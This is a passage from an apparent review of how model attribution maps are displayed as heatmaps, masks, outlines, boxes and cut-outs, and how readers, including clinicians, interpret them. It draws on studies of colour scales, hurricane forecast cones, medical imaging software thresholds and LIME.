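The researchers had expected Cividis to narrow the gaps, but the gaps were wider than with BWR. This is decent evidence that an accessible colour scale does not by itself make heatmaps equally easy for everyone. It is weaker evidence that Cividis widens the gaps, because the tests compared the two groups within each scale, not the scales with each other. The reported numbers also look inconsistent. The paper gives the same group sizes for all three scales, but with groups that large, a gap of 0.46 in confidence should have a p-value far below the reported 0.0016. The figures for Cividis and Coolwarm probably come from fewer people and are less certain than they appear.

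The accuracy result is also weak evidence about colour. If people can hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones with any of the heatmaps, then the heatmaps contain no useful information for a better colour scale to make clearer. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the task, the attribution methods or the heatmap format may explain the low accuracy.

### Edges that are not in the data

Jet is a rainbow colour scale that runs from dark blue through cyan, green and yellow to dark red. A grey scale gets steadily lighter as the score rises, but jet's lightness and colour intensity change direction sharply around cyan and yellow. People also sort colours into categories, and they can tell a blue from a green faster and more accurately than they can tell two blues apart. As a result, a smooth change in scores can look like a row of coloured bands with edges between them.

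In the jet colour map, the dog's head from the earlier example is dark red, the leash is green and the other eight regions are shades of blue. The front legs score ten times as high as the faintest background patches but are also blue, while the leash, which scores only twice as high as the front legs, is green. A reader could easily think the regions fall into three classes, although the model only gave each region a score.

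Visualisation researchers had long warned about these bands, but in *Examining Implicit Discretization in Spectral Schemes*, Quinan, Padilla and colleagues (2019) found that nobody had tested whether people see them in the same places. They showed 62 people three datasets: a straight ramp, a gradient spreading out from a point, and the terrain of Hawaii Island. Each appeared in jet, in two other rainbow scales and in grey. Participants counted the colour categories or boundaries they saw, then marked where the boundaries lay. The researchers excluded six people who had marked unusually many boundaries, leaving 56 in the analysis.

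With all three rainbow scales, people's marks clustered around the same values, and the clusters were unevenly spaced. With the grey scale, people made fewer marks, and these were more spread out. Readers of a rainbow heatmap therefore apply several thresholds that nobody chose. Bordt and colleagues' plotting code uses jet, a rainbow scale, so its readers apply these thresholds in addition to the one the code sets deliberately.

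A caption can't simply list these thresholds, because they differ from one image to another. The clusters were in different places for the ramp and the radial gradient, even though both change smoothly, and the researchers could not explain why. They found no sign that features of the terrain attracted boundaries, although they had expected this. People still saw bands in the Kindlmann scale, a rainbow scale whose lightness rises steadily, and agreed on where its boundaries were.

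The bands are not always harmful. Quinan and colleagues review experiments in which people estimated quantities accurately from rainbow scales. In one study, climate scientists made larger errors with jet when comparing average magnitudes across maps, but the colour bands helped them compare differences.

### Bins chosen on purpose

A designer can also create bands deliberately, by dividing the scores into bins and giving each bin a single shade. Padilla, Quinan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of Binning 2D Scalar Fields*, tested this with a grey map of terrain between 75 and 510 metres high. They assigned 499 people to five groups. One group saw continuous shading, and the other four each saw one bin size: 10, 20, 30 or 40 metres. Everyone did the same 12 tasks, including clicking on the highest point and ranking areas by steepness.

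Whether bins helped depended on the task, as three of the results show.

| Task | Continuous shading | 40-metre bins |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the highest point | average error of 21 m | average error of 14 m |
| Read off the lowest elevation next to a chosen point | average error of 135 m | average error of 86 m |
| Say which of two areas is higher on average | 86% correct | 63% correct |

Bins help people read off a value because matching one grey among many to a legend is hard. They may also help people find the peak because its bin stands out as a distinct patch. But people comparing two averages need the small differences that wide bins remove.

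Padilla and colleagues conclude that continuous shading never had a clear advantage in accuracy, which is true in the sense that some bin width always did about as well. On the averaging task, accuracy reached 87% with 30-metre bins, but with 40-metre bins it was 23 percentage points lower than with continuous shading. Many of the other tasks showed no reliable difference. Those about steepness were hard to interpret because participants seemed to assume that steep places are near peaks.

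People with continuous shading were faster than people with at least some of the binned versions in eight of the 12 tasks, the only ones in which completion times differed significantly. They took 10.9 seconds to find the highest point, compared with an average of 14 seconds with bins. Some cartographers had argued that bins save time. The researchers suggest that continuous shading may lead people to answer quickly without careful inspection.

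These results support contour maps more than masks. Even the coarsest version had about 11 shades, whereas a mask has two. The researchers note that they did not test very coarse scales with three or five bins. If 11 shades can be too few for comparing averages, a mask is likely to be worse. It may still be good for locating a peak if the threshold is high enough.

### Hurricane cones

The US National Hurricane Center publishes forecasts in a form close to a binary mask. It draws a cone around a storm's expected track, wide enough to contain about two thirds of the deviations from the expected track in past forecasts. The risk declines gradually with distance from the track, without a sudden change at the border. The cone shows only where the centre of the storm may go, and the damage can extend much further. Yet most Floridians in a University of Miami survey thought the shaded area showed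 the places the storm would affect, the Miami Herald reported. The *Final Literature Review Summary Report*, a review of research on the cone, calls it a binary representation and warns that people outside it may feel falsely secure.

In *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues measured this effect with 20 students in Florida and 22 in Colorado. Each student decided 288 times whether to evacuate a town before a simulated hurricane. Half the forecasts appeared as cones and half as 50 small squares moving along possible paths. The towns lay at 13 positions, up to two standard deviations from the middle of the forecast, and the cone's border was at one standard deviation.

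With the cone, the Florida students evacuated 78% of the towns inside the border and did not evacuate 79% of those outside it. The distance at which they evacuated half the towns matched the border for both narrow and wide cones. The Colorado students' halfway point was further out, but their decisions changed about as abruptly. With the moving squares, both groups' evacuation rates fell more gradually. The cone produced these abrupt changes even though written instructions had told everyone that hazardous conditions can occur outside it.

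Students also evacuated towns further out when they saw the squares, but this comparison is less fair. The cone ends at one standard deviation and some squares travelled beyond it, so the squares visibly covered more of the coast. The abrupt change at the cone's border is better evidence that people treat the line as dividing two categories. The squares' motion probably didn't cause the difference, because *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021) reports similar decisions when the possible tracks were static lines.

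In later work with similar results, Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) found that people's sense of needing to evacuate or prepare dropped sharply when hurricane forecasts were shown as cones, and more gradually when they were shown as animated tracks. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories* (Witt, Labe and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracks' design also influenced how non-experts judged the risk, through the density of the moving icons and whether they formed one cluster or two.

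Shading a storm forecast cone by probability does not necessarily stop people from misreading it. The cone widens only because the forecast becomes less certain. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw a shaded cone made the same mistake as people who saw a plain one. They expected more damage at later points on the track, where the cone is wider, and were more likely than people who saw individual tracks to say that the storm was growing. The border apparently influenced their reading more than the shading did, which is a reason to be careful about outlining the bright part of a heatmap.

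### From weather maps to attribution masks

The hurricane studies concern weather maps, and none of them tested attribution masks. Their findings would carry over only under certain conditions.

A reader who sees a sharp division at the edge of the mask is wrong only if the scores fall gradually across it, as the risk does across the border of the cone. They often do in Grad-CAM maps, which have smooth slopes. In a LIME map, the score may jump from one superpixel to the next, and where it does, the reader is right to see a sharp division.

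Readers would also have to use the mask to make decisions about particular places, as the students did about particular towns. A developer does this when checking whether the model used the leash. The position of one edge may matter less to someone who is only judging overlap, such as whether the mask covers the dog.

Most importantly, readers would have to mistake the edge of the mask for the line between what the model used and what it ignored. They might make this mistake even more readily than with a storm forecast cone, because a mask hides everything outside its edge. The coast outside a cone stays visible, and in the experiment a red circle marked the town in question. Most people also know that a storm can change course, but few have comparable experience with attribution scores. However, a developer who chose the threshold knows that it is only a cut-off and may give the edge less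 weight.

An experiment could test this by showing one group of readers a mask with points marked at fixed distances inside and outside its edge, and asking whether the model relied on each point. A second group would answer the same questions about a heatmap of the same scores. If the share of "yes" answers fell abruptly at the edge for the mask but gradually for the heatmap, the effect would have carried over. The heatmap should be in grey, because the jet colour map would add visible edges.

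## Medical images: heatmaps, outlines and boxes judged by clinicians

Doctors who read scans make decisions about particular places, as the students did with the hurricane forecasts. An eye doctor must decide whether a dark dot on a retina is a bleed, and a radiologist whether a pale patch on a lung is a tumour. If a drawing of the model's output leaves such a spot unmarked, the doctor may not look at it again. Several research groups have asked clinicians to compare drawings, but most collected ratings, and only a few measured whether diagnoses became more accurate.

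### Most of the attribution is too faint to see

Sundararajan and colleagues first measured how much of the attribution is visible in a plain heatmap, which scales the scores linearly without clipping. For the fireboat photograph, the plain heatmap looks much like one showing only the 500 highest-scoring pixels. Those pixels hold 7.7% of the total attribution, so more than 90% of it is practically invisible.

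The researchers found the same pattern in 63 images with three attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. With each method, a plain heatmap shows about 500 of roughly a million pixels, but showing 80% of the attribution takes about 150,000, because most of it is spread across many pixels with low scores.

The tail of low-scoring pixels matters because readers look for features, such as a jet of water or a burst blood vessel, rather than single pixels. A hundred pixels that each score 4% of the maximum together have four times the attribution of the brightest pixel, but they all look black when shown at 4% of full brightness.

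This is why the researchers clip the highest scores. For photographs of the retina, they clipped both ends, setting scores below the 30th percentile to zero and scores above the 95th to a single maximum. The 65% of pixels in between kept their gradation.

One of these photographs showed severe diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes), which the model had diagnosed correctly. The plain heatmap left out many of the small bleeds and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) and only faintly showed a group of abnormal vessels that indicates severe disease. The clipped heatmap showed all of these, and both ophthalmologists who assessed the image preferred it.

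The clipped heatmap also highlighted a notch in the image unrelated to the disease. The researchers suspect that some camera makes supplied an unusual share of certain cases, so the model learned to use the notch as a clue. A developer would want to know this, and a drawing that shows only the brightest pixels could easily hide it.

### From a heatmap to an outline

Doctors want to inspect the photograph themselves, and a brighter heatmap covers more of it. Sundararajan and colleagues mention letting the reader switch the colours on and off. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) asked for the same option, because many wanted to form their own impression first.

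Outlines are another solution. The researchers first clean up the map with two standard image-processing operations, one that fills small holes and one that removes small isolated specks. Then they draw the outlines in four steps:

1. Turn the map into a binary mask by setting every nonzero score to 1.
2. Divide the mask into connected components, which are groups of touching pixels.
3. Add up the attribution inside each component and keep the few components with the highest totals.
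4. Draw only the border of each one.

A threshold of zero removes the weakest scores if clipping at the low end has already set them to zero. The third step is a second threshold, and it favours large regions. A faint component of 1,000 pixels that each score 0.01 has a total of 10, while a bright one of 20 pixels that each score 0.3 has a total of 6. The bright component therefore ranks lower and may be removed, even though on a retina it could be a microaneurysm.

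Like a mask, an outline has no gradation inside it. But it doesn't hide the rest of the photograph as a mask does, so a doctor can still find a lesion that the outline missed.

### What the ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested the drawings with five ophthalmologists. The first experiment compared plain heatmaps with clipped ones for 87 retinal photographs, and the second compared clipped heatmaps with outlines for 51 photographs. Two of the five doctors assessed each photograph. They graded the disease from the photograph alone, then saw two drawings of the same attribution map side by side and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. They could also report that a drawing had missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones.

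The doctors preferred plain heatmaps and outlines to clipped heatmaps, each by about two to one, although both missed important features more often than the clipped heatmaps did. The researchers think the clean-up step probably removed some small features before the software drew the outlines.

In both experiments, doctors preferred the drawing that showed less. The clipped heatmaps highlighted more features that the doctors considered irrelevant, and once a drawing showed the essential features, they saw little value in adding others. However, doctors cited a missed feature in 31 of the 36 judgements in which they did not prefer the outline. The researchers conclude that they had probably clipped too aggressively, and suggest letting readers adjust the setting with a slider.

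Zhao and colleagues' participants did the opposite, accepting maps that were too large more readily than maps that were too small. The tasks may explain the difference. Zhao's participants had to check that a map covered an object, whereas the doctors had just examined the retina and could fill in a lesion the map missed.

These results don't show that outlines are better than plain heatmaps, because the researchers had no time to compare the two directly. The margins of error are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if every judgement were independent, when all of them came from the same five people.

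More importantly, doctors' preference for a drawing does not show that it improves diagnosis. They had already diagnosed each photograph before they saw the drawings. If a doctor had missed a lesion, a drawing that also left it out would look complete, and one that highlighted it might seem to include something irrelevant. The notch would also count against the clipped heatmap, even though the model may have used the notch.

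Sundararajan and colleagues recognise this problem and say they should ideally have measured the doctors' accuracy. To reduce the risk that doctors would favour drawings that confirmed their own view, they chose a task in which doctors could easily find every sign of disease. But doctors who can already find every sign unaided have the least to gain from a drawing, so the result may not apply to difficult scans.

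### Boxes rated above heatmaps

A bounding box shows even less than an outline, since it marks a location but not a shape. Clinicians still rated boxes well above heatmaps in Wagner and Schlippe's (2026) survey, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The participants were 28 physicians and five medical students, and about four of the 33 worked in radiology. They rated eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, plus a diagnosis with no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

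| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box with a written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

Participants rated the heatmap lower than no explanation on every measure except completeness. Familiarity may have raised the ratings for boxes, which resemble the marks doctors make themselves.

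The ophthalmologists' test compared two drawings of the same scores, but the survey's example heatmap and box showed different conditions. The heatmap accompanied a diagnosis of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the box one of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from the X-rays or from how well each drawing located the problem.

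Wagner and Schlippe also tested decisions by showing participants one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation and asking for their own diagnosis. Across all kinds, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but even the top-rated combination of box and report led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses.

Here both the ratings and the decisions count against heatmaps, but the evidence from the decisions is weak. There were only two cases per explanation, so one difficult X-ray could account for the whole difference. The result for the box with a report is more informative because it shows that an explanation can get high ratings while many readers still make mistakes.

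### Radiographers who disagreed with the heatmap

Radiographers take X-ray images, and in the UK some have further training that qualifies them to write diagnoses. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 of these reporting radiographers. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, shoulders and hands. For each set, they marked any abnormality, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image, and finally saw whether the model had classified the set as normal or abnormal.

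The radiographers judged the heatmap's location on 144 occasions when they had found an abnormality. They fully agreed with it 32 times, partly agreed 46 times and disagreed 66 times (46%). In contrast, their majority diagnosis matched the model's on 26 of the 30 sets.

That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the first figure uses individual answers and the second uses the group's majority. Individual radiographers disagreed with the verdict in 23 of 216 responses, or 11%. It is also harder to agree on a location than on a yes or no, which two people can match by chance half the time. Still, the gap between 46% and 11% is large, and many of these heatmaps evidently highlighted places where an expert saw nothing wrong.

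The disagreement could mean that Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurred the location, or that the model reached the right answer from the wrong part of the image. The radiographers' opinions can't show which is true, because they are about where the abnormality is, not what the model used.

Radiographers trusted the model less when they disagreed with it, and trust was more strongly related to agreement with the heatmap than to agreement with the diagnosis. A poorly placed heatmap may therefore reduce trust in a model even when its diagnosis is right. But trust had little influence on the radiographers' decisions in this study. They said they would change their diagnosis in only two of the 216 responses.

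### Accuracy before and after a heatmap

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) later measured accuracy instead of agreement. They tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, giving each participant three of 21 sets of X-rays. Participants gave a diagnosis for each image, saw its heatmap and answered again. After finishing all the images in a set, they saw the model's written diagnosis and its percentage confidence, then gave a final answer.

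The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the nine sets in which something was wrong with the patient.

| Group | X-ray alone | After the heatmap | After the written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.4 | 64.5 | 84.8 |
| Average of the two groups | 65.9 | 57.6 | 72.4 |

On average, accuracy fell by about eight points after the heatmap, and most of the drop came from the students. Across all 21 sets, accuracy barely changed, from about 53% before the heatmaps to 52% after.

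The fall is the more reliable of the two changes, because it compares answers about the same image before and after the heatmap. The rise after the written diagnosis is harder to interpret, because by then participants had seen all the images in the set together, and a fracture invisible from one angle may be obvious from another. The researchers asked for a diagnosis at that point, before revealing the model's, but left those answers out of the analysis. Including them would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra views.

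The model was also poor, and was right on only 12 of the 21 sets, so many of its heatmaps came with a wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose it deliberately to see how people respond to a weak system. Most participants looked at the X-rays on a phone or a home computer, which may partly explain why their accuracy was so low from the start. The experiment is decent evidence that heatmaps from a weak model can mislead inexperienced readers, but we can learn little from it about heatmaps from a good one.

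### Measured accuracy with outlines and heatmaps

*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the display itself. It compared three ways of showing the same output from Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product for detecting abnormalities on chest X-rays. The first outlined each suspicious region and printed the confidence score next to it. The second showed a heatmap in which red meant high confidence and blue meant low. The third combined the two.

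*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, which describes a slightly later version of this product, reports that the developers trained the network pixel by pixel as well as image by image. The heatmap scores estimate where an abnormality is, whereas the attribution maps discussed so far estimate what influenced the output. A wrong location is therefore an error by the software, and doctors can check the location against a CT scan.

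Five trainee radiologists read the X-rays of 249 emergency patients three times, once with each display, in random order and with at least a month between sessions. An experienced radiologist had used CT scans to establish that 162 of the patients had a significant abnormality.

| Display | Abnormal X-rays recognised | Individual abnormalities found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 68.2% | 63.9% | 75.2% |
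| Heatmap | 70.3% | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Both | 71.5% | 67.5% | 77.0% |

The combined display did better than the outline on all three measures. The heatmap did significantly better than the outline only in the number of individual abnormalities found, and it did not differ significantly from the combined display on any measure. False alarms were about equally common with all three displays.

The differences are small. On 162 abnormal X-rays, the 3.3-percentage-point gap between the combined display and the outline comes to about five more patients per reader. All three sessions included the software's results, so the study can't show how much any display improved on reading without the software.

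Hong and colleagues thought that readers of a heatmap might neglect blue regions, much as Zhao and colleagues' participants seem to have discounted faint ones. An outline looks the same at any level of confidence, so it could make readers less likely to neglect weak detections. If readers did neglect blue regions, this did not outweigh the heatmap's advantages, and Hong and colleagues suggest that the colours drew more attention to the abnormalities.

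Attention was only one obstacle. The trainees must also have seen many correct marks and rejected them, because the software alone recognised 84.6% of the abnormal X-rays, far more than they did with any display. They had some reason to be cautious, since the software also raised more false alarms, but their caution limits how much a better drawing can help.

After the last session, three of the five trainees preferred the combined display, one the outline and one the heatmap. The average preference matched the measured accuracy, although the combined display also scored highest for visual fatigue. With five people, the match could easily be a coincidence. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, found that the display affected how well radiologists detected lung nodules and masses, but that radiologists did not perform best with the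 displays they preferred.

Preferences also vary between professions. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (2023), 59% of clinicians preferred a colour heatmap for chest X-rays, while 69% of radiologists preferred a grey one. A manufacturer that chose its display by surveying preferences would get a different answer depending on whom it asked, and wouldn't learn which display led to more correct diagnoses.

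### What a missing box means

A heatmap can help a radiologist correct a serious mistake. In a case published by the Radiological Society of North America, a radiologist with 16 years' experience read a chest X-ray as normal. The radiologist changed the decision after seeing a heatmap that marked a possible cancer with a score of 89%, and a CT scan showed a mass 6.8 centimetres across. If the score had fallen below the software's display threshold, the radiologist would not have seen the mark.

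BoneView, made by the French company Gleamer, marks fractures on X-rays using two confidence thresholds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 1.1 in March 2023. The software draws a dotted box around a region that passes the lower threshold and a solid box around one that passes the higher threshold. If no region reaches the lower threshold, it draws none and reports "NO FRACT". Grand Challenge's *BoneView* entry, an online product description that the vendor supplied in 2025, lists the thresholds as 50% and 90%, so a region at 49% confidence is left unmarked, just like one at 1%.

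Gleamer set the lower threshold to catch as many fractures as possible. In its test on adults, 92.8% of the examinations with a fracture passed this threshold, and 81.1% of those without one stayed below it. At the higher threshold, the figures were 84.1% and 93.2%. The table applies these rates to 5,000 hypothetical examinations, 1,000 of which show a fracture.

| Display | With a fracture | Without a fracture | Share with a fracture |
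|---|---|---|---|
| At least one solid box | 841 | 272 | 76% |
| Only dotted boxes | 87 | 484 | 15% |
| No box | 72 | 3,244 | 2% |

A missing box is good evidence against a fracture, since it lowers the probability from 20% to about 2%. But 72 of the 1,000 examinations with a fracture have no box, and the label "NO FRACT" doesn't indicate that a fracture may have been missed. The remaining risk also depends on how common fractures are among the patients, and would be about 8% if half of the examinations showed a fracture.

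Only 15% of examinations with a dotted box have a fracture, compared with 20% of all examinations, because most fractures get a solid box. A reader would probably take a dotted box to mean that a fracture is more likely than usual. The box is still worth checking, because a fracture is about seven times as likely as with no box, and the box shows where to look. But a confidence score between 50% and 90% does not mean that 50% to 90% of patients with such a score have a fracture.

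BoneView draws a white frame around every image it has processed and reports "NOT AVAILABLE" for images it isn't designed to read. Without these signs, a reader could mistake an unprocessed X-ray for one with no findings. Readers also need to know what the software is designed to detect. The version the FDA cleared in 2023 marks only fractures, so a missing box is no evidence against a bone tumour.

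Lunit's chest X-ray software also has a display threshold. It shows a region and its score only if the score exceeds 15%, according to *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*. Hong and colleagues used the same setting, so even their heatmaps showed nothing below it. At this threshold, the software's sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases it flags, was 95% in the manufacturer's internal tests and 84.6% among Hong and colleagues' emergency patients. Part of the gap may come from conditions such as fluid around the lungs, which the study counted as abnormalities but which were not among the three findings this version was designed to detect.

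Lunit states that its breast-screening software does not mark "visible but not suspicious lesions". If a radiologist sees a lump that the software has not marked, the software may have detected it and given it a low score, or it may have missed it. A low score would be weak evidence that the lump is harmless and a miss would be no evidence, but the radiologist can't tell from the screen which happened. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review of screening technology, already said that radiologists must not disregard a finding just because the software left it unmarked.

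A clinic can't always look up the hidden scores. The manufacturer of hChestXR, another chest X-ray product, set its threshold at 50 out of 100. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could not test whether a lower threshold would have caught more disease, because scores of 50 or below were not available. Thresholds also differ between products, so a reader can't carry over experience from one to another. In *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, the recommended threshold was 15 out of 100 for Lunit's product and 0.5 out of 1 for a competitor's.

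Some products now let the clinic choose between settings. Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.2, software for finding breast cancer on three-dimensional mammograms, has three, and FDA (2026) documents give the results for each on 3,277 examinations.

| Threshold | Cancers detected | Examinations without cancer correctly left negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 91.1% | 77.6% |
| 0.3 | 88.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 93.4% |

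Raising the threshold from its lowest setting to its highest prevents false alarms for about 158 of every 1,000 women without cancer, but the software then misses about 96 more of every 1,000 cancers. A lesion with a score of 0.4 would be marked in a clinic that sets the threshold below 0.4 but not in one that sets it above, although the software analysed it the same way in both. A radiologist who works in both clinics needs to know each one's threshold to judge what an unmarked scan means.

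## Cut-out image regions: explanations that are binary from the start

A display threshold such as Lunit's hides scores that the software has already calculated, so the manufacturer could show more of them by lowering the threshold. Some explanation methods choose a set of regions as part of the calculation, so changing the display afterwards would reveal less. The usual display is a cut-out, which keeps the chosen parts of the photograph and turns the rest grey or black.

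### How LIME makes a cut-out

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. For a photograph, it works in six steps:

1. Divide the photograph into superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies. For each copy, keep a random selection of superpixels and paint the others grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label in question.
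4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls. Copies that resemble the original count most.
5. Fit a linear model that estimates the probability by adding up one number for each visible superpixel. At most K superpixels may have a number other than zero.
6. Show the superpixels with positive numbers and grey out the rest.

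In the fifth step, Ribeiro and colleagues select K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and then recalculate the weights using only those K. Only the selected superpixels have final weights, and the cut-out shows them all in the same way even though their weights differ.

Each label gets its own cut-out. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic. The cut-out for "electric guitar", made with K set to 10, suggested that the fretboard had caused the mistake.

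Because the copies are random, LIME can give different results each time it runs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists this instability among the method's main problems, along with linear models that don't match the classifier's behaviour. A cut-out can make the instability look worse than it is, because a superpixel that barely makes the selection in one run may be left out of the next, even if its estimated weight has hardly changed.

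### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether cut-outs would expose a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

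The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

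| | Before the cut-outs | After the cut-outs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This experiment had right answers, unlike Zhao and colleagues' overlap judgements, because the researchers had deliberately built in the fault. But it had no control group, so it can't rule out that some students thought of snow just from looking at the two mistakes again. That probably doesn't explain a rise from 12 to 25. The experiment also can't show that a cut-out works better than a heatmap, because nobody saw a heatmap.

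A binary display suited this classifier unusually well because its decisions depended almost entirely on one cue, snow, which was easy to name and lay in a different part of the photograph from the animal. Greying out the husky and leaving the snow visible therefore lost little information about how much each region mattered.

If there had been a second, weaker cue, such as the animal's ears, the same display would have exaggerated its importance, as the two-region mask did with the dog's leash. A large K has a similar effect. If only two superpixels matter and K is 10, the fit can fill the other eight places with superpixels whose weights are close to zero, and the cut-out will include any with positive weights.

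A cut-out also can't show which property of a region the classifier used. The students who named snow identified the right region, but the classifier also responded to light backgrounds, so it may have been using brightness. Ribeiro and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so no selection of superpixels can explain the prediction.

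### Pneumonia and the wrong kind of cue

In X-rays, pneumonia shows up as cloudiness in the lungs. A classifier has to use the same places whether the lungs are cloudy or clear, so marking those places reveals little about its decision. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested what people learn from such marks.

The researchers recruited people online, divided them into three groups and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. One group saw LIME's five most important superpixels, and another saw a heatmap made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction back through the network. The third saw counterfactual images, X-rays that a second network had altered to change the classifier's prediction, for example by making cloudy lungs look clear. Participants could fade each explanation in and out with a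 slider.

Participants predicted the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays and learned its actual answer after each prediction. The researchers had chosen the X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. At the end, participants described what they thought the classifier based its answers on.

The LIME group predicted the classifier's answers 1.55 standard deviations less accurately than the counterfactual group, and its descriptions were 0.66 standard deviations worse. Some people who saw LIME or LRP wrote about organs outside the lungs. One thought that, to diagnose healthy lungs, the AI "needs to see the green near the bottom of the chest", although green was only the colour of the marks added to the X-ray.

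Yet the LIME group's trust in the system was not significantly lower than the counterfactual group's, and Mertes and colleagues suggest that this trust might not be justified. The evidence that the two groups trusted the system equally is weak. The p-value was 0.07, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the reported test statistic of −0.29 is much too close to zero to give that p-value. A statistic near −2.3 would fit, and would mean that the LIME group trusted the system moderately less. The evidence that the groups differed in understanding is much stronger.

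A continuous map would probably not have helped. Participants who saw the LRP heatmap were about as bad at predicting the classifier's output as those who saw cut-out regions, and scored 1.47 standard deviations below the counterfactual group. Both displays showed where the evidence was in the image, but participants needed to know what it looked like.

### Regions found by search

A mask made by thresholding doesn't show what the model would output if given only the parts the mask keeps. In the dog example, the head and the leash hold 60% of the attribution. Nobody has run the classifier on a picture of just a head and a leash, so its output might be "dog" or something else.

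LIME runs the classifier on partial pictures, but its linear weights can hide how regions work together. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 if either the snow or the ears are visible, and 0 otherwise. A linear model with a constant term, fitted to the four possible combinations with equal weight, gives snow and ears 0.45 each. If the probability is instead 0.9 only when both are visible, the weights are the same and only the constant changes. A cut-out would show both regions in both cases, although in the first case either region would be enough on its own.

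Other methods test candidate regions on the model to find a sufficient set, a group of parts that preserves the prediction when everything else is hidden. A set S is sufficient if f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the input with everything outside S masked, f is the model's score for the label, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. S is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. The threshold τ applies to the model's output, whereas the thresholds in earlier sections apply to attributions.

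Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the smallest sufficient region of a photograph. They first fix the visible area, a, at a value such as 10% of the image. Then they look for m_a, the mask of that area that gives the label its highest score when everything outside the mask is blurred. They repeat this for six areas between 5% and 80% and choose

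a* = min{a : score with mask m_a ≥ τ},

with τ usually set to the score of the whole photograph. The mask with area a* is the extremal perturbation.

To find each mask, they start with the whole photograph visible and adjust the mask 1,600 times in the direction that raises the score. Mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during this process. To push them towards a binary mask of the right size, they sort the values and penalise any difference from a list of zeros and ones in which the share of ones is *a*. They allow only smooth masks, because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that raise the score but reveal little about how the network normally behaves.

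For a photograph of a porcupine, a mask covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the full photograph. Blurring the best 20% of the image and keeping the rest lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image.

Fong and colleagues say that no smaller mask would reach the required score, but their search doesn't guarantee this, because it tries only six areas and could miss a better mask within each. Their figures also black out the hidden regions for clarity, whereas the network was given them blurred.

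Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, work with separate units, such as pixels or words, and replace hidden ones with an average value. Their method finds sufficient input subsets in four steps:

1. Try hiding each visible unit in turn, and permanently hide the one whose loss leaves the score highest. Repeat until everything is hidden, keeping a record of the order.
2. Bring the units back in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored units form the first sufficient set.
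3. Hide that set and search the remaining units for another.
4. Stop when the remaining units together can no longer reach τ.

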